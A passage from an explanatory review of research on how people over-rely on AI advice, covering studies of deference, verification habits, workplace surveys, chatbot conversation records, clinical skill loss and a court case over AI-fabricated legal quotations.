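The critics who consider surrender a form of ordinary deference predicted that a confident human would have produced much the same results as the Wharton chatbot. Experiment 4 compared human and AI advisers, using data from 386 adults recruited online, after exclusions. Some got advice from GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant, whom the researchers had told to argue for an answer chosen at random. The researchers didn't tell the people receiving advice which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI recognised it as an AI. Everyone learned the right answer after each conversation.

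| People who ended up with the adviser's answer | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 83% | 65% |
| First conversation, if the adviser disagreed with them | 83% | 50% |
| Final question, adviser always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Final question, adviser right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Final question, adviser now right | 78% | 65% |
| Final question, adviser now wrong | 63% | 33% |

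The headline figures of 83% and 65% include conversations in which the adviser supported the answer the person already had. The final question gives a fairer comparison because the adviser always disagreed with the person. On that question, people adopted the AI's answer about 71% of the time and the human's about 48%. When the adviser was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer almost twice as often as the human's.

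People who had seen the AI give four right answers were much more likely to accept its fifth answer than people who had seen it get two wrong. For human advisers, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

These results contradict the critics' prediction if it covers any human who gives the same answers. But the critics had in mind someone like a doctor or a self-assured colleague, and these advisers were strangers with no special knowledge. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they used mathematics in 13% of their conversations, compared with 59% for the AI. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one said Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for the AI.

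They argued against their own first answer about half the time. On the final question, they did about equally well when arguing for their own answer (50%) and against it (48%), so insincerity doesn't seem to explain their poor performance.

People's beliefs about the adviser seem to have mattered less than what the adviser wrote. Slightly more than half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they followed the advice about as often (51%) as those who recognised a human (47%). If people deferred to AI simply because it was AI, the mistaken group should have deferred noticeably more. The evidence is weak, because only about 120 people had a human adviser and they said whether they thought it was human or AI after the final conversation, but it supports the critics. A well-informed human with the same arguments might have been as persuasive as GPT-5.

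It is less clear that "deference" describes what happened. In Experiment 3, the one-line messages came close to testing pure deference because they gave the AI's answer without reasons. They changed 17% of students' answers on the final question, while conversations changed 42%. Most of the AI's influence came from its arguments, so many of these people were persuaded rather than merely deferential. Some may have accepted the arguments because they sounded expert, which would be closer to surrender, but the figures don't measure how many did.

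The Wharton chatbot gave a short explanation and did not press people who doubted it, so its advice fell somewhere between these two kinds. How often people followed advice after a five-minute argument is therefore a poor guide to how often they would copy a brief reply, and the experiment can't show whether the Wharton participants were deferring to the chatbot as they would to a person.

A better test would show people identical advice under two labels. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* includes an experiment in this format. Participants judge a visual pattern, see a choice labelled as another participant's or a computer algorithm's, and can then change their own. Neither adviser explains its choice. To test the critics' prediction, researchers would need to use the Wharton puzzles and show the chatbot's explanation under both labels.

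### Who checks the answer?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier research on AI errors into studies of scepticism, verification and reliance. A study that measures one of these can miss the others. This matters here because cognitive surrender is mainly a failure to verify answers, while the Wharton experiments measured reliance on them.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked AI answers. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. People could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

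Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so for some questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, although, as in the Wharton experiments, they answered the trust questions after the task. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

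People therefore seem to have checked or not checked out of habit, rather than in response to suspicious answers. This modestly supports treating surrender as a disposition. The same people skipped the check on questions about finance, geography, law and biology, a wider range than seven similar puzzles. But the experiment lasted only one session, and researchers would need to test the same people again to know whether the habit lasts.

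The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. Visiting other AI tools did predict higher accuracy overall, but not on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. The choice of questions probably explains much of why checking did not help more. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that current chatbots could plausibly get wrong, so they picked ones on which online sources conflict. They made the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. Someone who searched conscientiously could easily find the same wrong answer again, and would count as having surrendered under the Wharton scoring rule if they gave it.

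The sample may also leave out some of the clearest cases of surrender. The researchers started with 231 people and removed those who had made no meaningful effort, including anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This precaution is sensible in most online studies, but here it may have removed people who accepted the AI's answers without checking them, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted to study.

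Half of the roughly 199 participants used a "warm" chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the other half used a neutral one. Shaw and Nave had not tested whether a humanlike manner encourages surrender. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

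Automation bias fits this experiment best of the three terms, because the browser log records whether people searched for information themselves. The 63 people who never opened an outside page may also have shown cognitive surrender, but the log can't show whether they compared the chatbot's answer with what they already knew. Asking them would only partly help, because people can misremember what they checked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) uses both methods, recording which links people follow and asking them which sources they used.

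In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from a GPT-4 chatbot. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and counted how many remained in people's finished work. They also logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting, and used a clustering method to find common sequences of these actions.

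People whose work contained fewer of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those with more of the errors often skipped the careful reading and copied whole sections at once. Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over a doubtful claim and asked it follow-up questions, but then accepted the claim anyway.

Liu and colleagues argue that final results alone can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance, which is also the main weakness of the Wharton count. Their logs partly separate the two, even when people hand in the same error. Copying a section without reading it resembles Ann's behaviour and fits cognitive surrender. Hesitating, asking and then giving in fits automation bias, in the form where a person notices a problem and discounts it.

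The separation is only partial. The researchers inferred what people were thinking by matching patterns of action to psychological theories and to participants' own accounts of their strategies. A person can also read a reply attentively without touching the mouse. In addition, the researchers instructed participants to use the chatbot and set time limits so that participants would need its help. The experiment therefore shows how people handled AI text under those conditions, not how often they would choose to rely on it.

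Asking people to reflect before answering might make the difference easier to see. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students answered alone and then consulted ChatGPT. Its final advice was wrong in a third of the trials that the researchers could score, and nobody had scripted the errors. Before answering again, one group also had to judge their own understanding and give reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. Those reasons bear more directly on surrender than a final answer does, though having to give them may prevent some of it.

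## Surveys, interviews and records of real use

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the questions and planted the AI's errors, so they knew which answers people should have rejected. Outside the laboratory they rarely know this, so they have to ask people how they use AI, read what people typed to it, or wait for a mistake to be discovered. None of these methods directly shows whether someone thought about an answer before accepting it.

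### What workers say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

People gave very different reasons for not thinking critically, so the other 41% can't be read as a rate of surrender. In their written answers, 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they had no time. Eleven said that checking wasn't their job. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing copy that colleagues then verified and rewrote, which is an ordinary division of labour. A salesperson with a daily quota came closer to surrender, but was well aware of having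 little room to ponder the results.

The 41% could also be too low, because people who don't notice that they have accepted something uncritically can't report it. Participants had also just seen the researchers' examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have helped them find some in their own work.

Counting how often people edit the AI's output wouldn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses a text unchanged may have judged it carefully and decided it needed no changes.

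Confidence in the AI's ability to do the particular task strongly predicted less reported critical thinking. Each extra point on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that a person reported it (coefficient −0.69, e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the model included these ratings, although it was the most consistent predictor of following the Wharton chatbot. The two results are compatible because the Wharton participants had only one kind of task, so their trust in AI and their confidence in it for that task may have been much the same thing.

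Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed how much effort six mental activities took. For recalling facts, people reported less effort in 72% of the relevant examples and more in 4%. For evaluating ideas and checking quality, the activity most relevant to surrender, they reported less effort in 55% and more in 16%.

The answer "less effort" is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, and people could choose it for different reasons. They might do as much critical thinking as before but find it easier with the AI's support, which would be offloading in the narrow sense. They might leave the critical thinking to the AI or do less of it, and either could be surrender. Or they might be thinking of the effort of the whole task, including the typing.

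### AI use, offloading and critical thinking scores

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a much-cited survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom, found that those who used AI more also did more cognitive offloading and scored lower on general critical thinking. The questionnaire measured critical thinking with both self-reports and test items.

The strength of these relationships is uncertain, because even the version of the article corrected in September 2025 gives two values for each correlation. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is none.)

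| | In the correlation matrix | In the summary of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and cognitive offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The first row is little evidence of how people treat AI's answers. Gerlich measured offloading as the use of digital devices for memory and problem-solving, so someone who uses ChatGPT all day will score high on both AI use and offloading almost by definition. Ann, who copied "10 cents" without reading it, and Dan, who used the chatbot only to solve his equation, could give identical answers about how often they use AI.

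Gerlich also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between AI use and critical thinking passes through offloading. The total effect of AI use was −0.42, of which −0.25 passed through offloading and −0.17 did not. He takes this to mean that using AI leads people to offload, which then weakens their critical thinking. But he measured everything at one time, and the same pattern could appear if people who dislike hard thinking turn to AI more often. There was some sign of this in Study 1 at Wharton, where people with a lower need for cognition opened the chat window more.

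Reliance on AI for decisions is probably the variable in Gerlich's survey closest to surrender. In his regression, it predicted *higher* critical thinking scores after controlling for AI use and the other variables. This probably doesn't reflect a real benefit, because a regression can give a predictor a misleading sign when it overlaps heavily with others. The result does show how little we can learn from the overall correlation about people who let AI decide for them.

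Later surveys of students have the same limits. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less mental engagement with their work, and having more experience with AI didn't prevent this. This survey also relied on students' ratings of themselves.

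### Students who could not judge their own code

Cassee and colleagues followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a team project in autumn 2025. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The students filled in a survey at the start of the course and after each of the project's two phases. Afterwards, eight of the 16 teams took part in four focus groups.

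In the closed questions, students rated statements on a scale, and their answers suggested that the project had gone well. Almost everyone agreed that AI had saved time or helped the team reach its goals. The main sign of a problem was that 15 students after the first phase, and 14 after the second, disagreed that AI had helped them learn software architecture.

The open-ended answers were less positive. One student found the AI "extremely helpful yet confusing" because they still didn't understand what the team was building. In a focus group, the moderator asked what people did when the AI gave them something they couldn't check. One student said they would try to keep going, another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. Others described getting stuck in code they couldn't follow, asking the AI to fix it, and ending up with a bigger problem. Several said they took no pride in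 the result.

Cassee and colleagues conclude that surveys like theirs are poorly suited to detecting surrender. The problem may be the statements they chose rather than closed questions in general. The five statements covered time, learning, team goals, the work of correcting the AI, and its influence on design decisions. None was about handing in code that the student couldn't explain. Many students evidently knew they had done this and could have ticked "yes".

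These students were often aware of what they were doing, which counts against defining surrender as something people fail to notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users and heard about both noticed and unnoticed lapses. One participant knew that they were accepting work without evaluating it and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said they might not realise it at all when very busy. A third noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't capture lapses that people never discovered, so they probably make surrender look more deliberate than it is.

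The Victoria students may also have had little judgment of their own to surrender. Twenty of the 43 had never done any web development, and one said that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. That sounds like epistemic deference, since a beginner can't check an unfamiliar programming framework as easily as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

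Some students regained their judgment, mostly by filling gaps in their knowledge. One team had accepted the AI's code without caring what was in it until the project failed badly just before the first deadline. All its members then spent three hours watching tutorials on their framework and concluded that the AI needed more guidance to handle it. Other students credited the teachers, who had relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI.

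One student's account is especially useful for distinguishing offloading from surrender. The student still relied heavily on AI in the second phase because the team had so much code to write, but felt more in control. They now kept each chat short, gave the AI only what it needed for the immediate problem, and wrote standing instructions for it. If this account is accurate, how much a person offloads can change separately from how carefully they supervise the AI. But this is one person's recollection, and the researchers couldn't test whether students understood their code as well as they said.

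The word "surrender" also came from the researchers, who arrived at it while interpreting the transcripts. They did not discuss it with the students or count how many had surrendered. They acknowledge that the large, open-ended project may have overwhelmed beginners, as such projects can even without AI.

### What people type to a chatbot

Conversation records preserve what people typed at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer chatbot service Claude.ai. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the AI company that runs Claude.ai. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations.

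The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Some of the conversations they found look very much like cognitive surrender. In one group, people asked what to say to a romantic interest and got back the exact words, emojis and advice on how many hours to wait. They accepted the message with little or no change and soon returned for the next one. Others asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulating them, and seemed to accept the answer.

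The usual measures of automation bias don't help much here, because they depend on knowing the right answer, and a break-up message doesn't have one. Shaw and Nave's definition of cognitive surrender, which involves handing over judgment and responsibility, fits these conversations better than it fits the bat-and-ball problem. A separate term may be most useful for conversations like these, though the Wharton puzzles couldn't test that.

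Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In 0.018% of all conversations, about one in 5,600, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically the person had sent a message the AI wrote and come back to say they regretted it. Since most people with such regrets have no reason to tell the chatbot, Sharma and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound.

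None of these figures is a rate of surrender. The researchers separate disempowerment from deference, because a person can defer to advice and still get the outcome they wanted. They also screened out purely technical conversations. Software development made up about 40% of use and had a rate of disempowerment potential below 1%, but that is no evidence that programmers check what they accept, because a Victoria student pasting in code they didn't understand would probably have counted as harmless.

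Even a full transcript doesn't show what the user was thinking or what they did afterwards. Someone who replies "perfect" to a draft may have only glanced at it, or may have read it closely and found that it said what they meant. They may then have rewritten it before sending it, or never sent it. The ratings are also approximate. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

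### Six careless cases or twenty-nine?

A more detailed log helps, as Dissanayake's team found in a laboratory study that followed their interviews. Thirty-six programmers used an AI agent to write short pieces of Python code while the researchers recorded their typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the required automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

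They handed in faulty code in 43 of the 71 such tasks with usable results. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where each attempt went wrong.

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the right one | 5 |
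| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Shaw and Nave describe surrender both as accepting an answer without verification and as accepting one with minimal scrutiny. At most six of the 43 cases (14%) fit the first description. The 23 with only general checks might also fit the second, which would raise the total to as many as 29 (67%). The five attempts that exposed the fault without the programmers recognising it look more like the form of automation bias in which people see contrary evidence but don't take it in.

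The clearest signs of careful work were spending longer on a task and typing for less of that time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they fixed the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Gaze and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. In a record of prompts, time spent reading would appear only as a gap, and a gap doesn't prove that anyone was thinking, since one of the people interviewed earlier described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

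In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others. But when the same person caught one fault and missed another, they usually rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught it. This gives survey researchers a practical reason to ask each person to compare two occasions instead of asking how careful they are in general.

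### Losing a skill is not the same as surrendering

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The centres had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

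The doctors had no AI answer to accept during those examinations, so surrender at that point can't have caused the fall. Loss of skill differs from surrender because it affects what people can do without an AI answer.

Cognitive surrender and loss of skill can each happen without the other. A doctor who carefully assesses every spot the AI highlights hasn't surrendered, but may get less practice at finding spots unprompted. Ann surrendered when she copied "10 cents", but her arithmetic was no worse afterwards. Many of the Victoria students had never had the skill, though they might have gained it by doing the work themselves.

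Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. But the Polish doctors still needed their skill, because they examined many patients without AI.

The study is also weaker evidence of lost skill than its headline figure suggests. The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. The doctors were also busier in the later period, performing 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, which was lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. That would be odd if lost skill were the only cause, unless the AI made up for only part of the loss.

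Shaw and Nave suggest that repeated deference erodes skill. To show this, researchers would need to record how often each doctor accepted the AI's judgment without examining the spot, and then check whether unaided detection fell most among the doctors who did so most often.

### A legal brief with invented quotations

In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in Noland v. Land of the Free. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The lawyer told the court that he had written the draft himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and checked it for errors with other AI tools. He had not read the final text before filing it, and said he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources.

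The court record best supports the term automation bias. Filing the false quotations was a commission error, because he could have exposed them by looking up the cases. The other AI tools probably failed to flag them, in which case his reliance on those tools also led to an omission error.

The lawyer began by offloading in the narrow sense, since he had written the argument and wanted help only with the prose. Like Dan, he stayed in charge of the problem but did not evaluate what came back. Whether this was surrender depends on what he thought he was accepting. He let the AI judge what the law says if he saw new quotations and trusted them, but he may not have known there was anything to judge if he believed the software had only polished his sentences. Filing the text unread would be closer to Shaw and Nave's autopilot route, which involves no thought from the person.

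The court had only his own account of this, given while he faced a penalty. It doesn't show whether he was short of time, or would have filed a junior colleague's edits unread too. Cases like his also reach the courts only because the AI was wrong, so they leave out lawyers who were just as uncritical but whose unread briefs happened to quote accurately.

The opposing lawyers had apparently not noticed the false quotations either, which was partly why the court declined to make him pay their costs. They hadn't looked up the cases, although they had no AI draft of their own to defer to.
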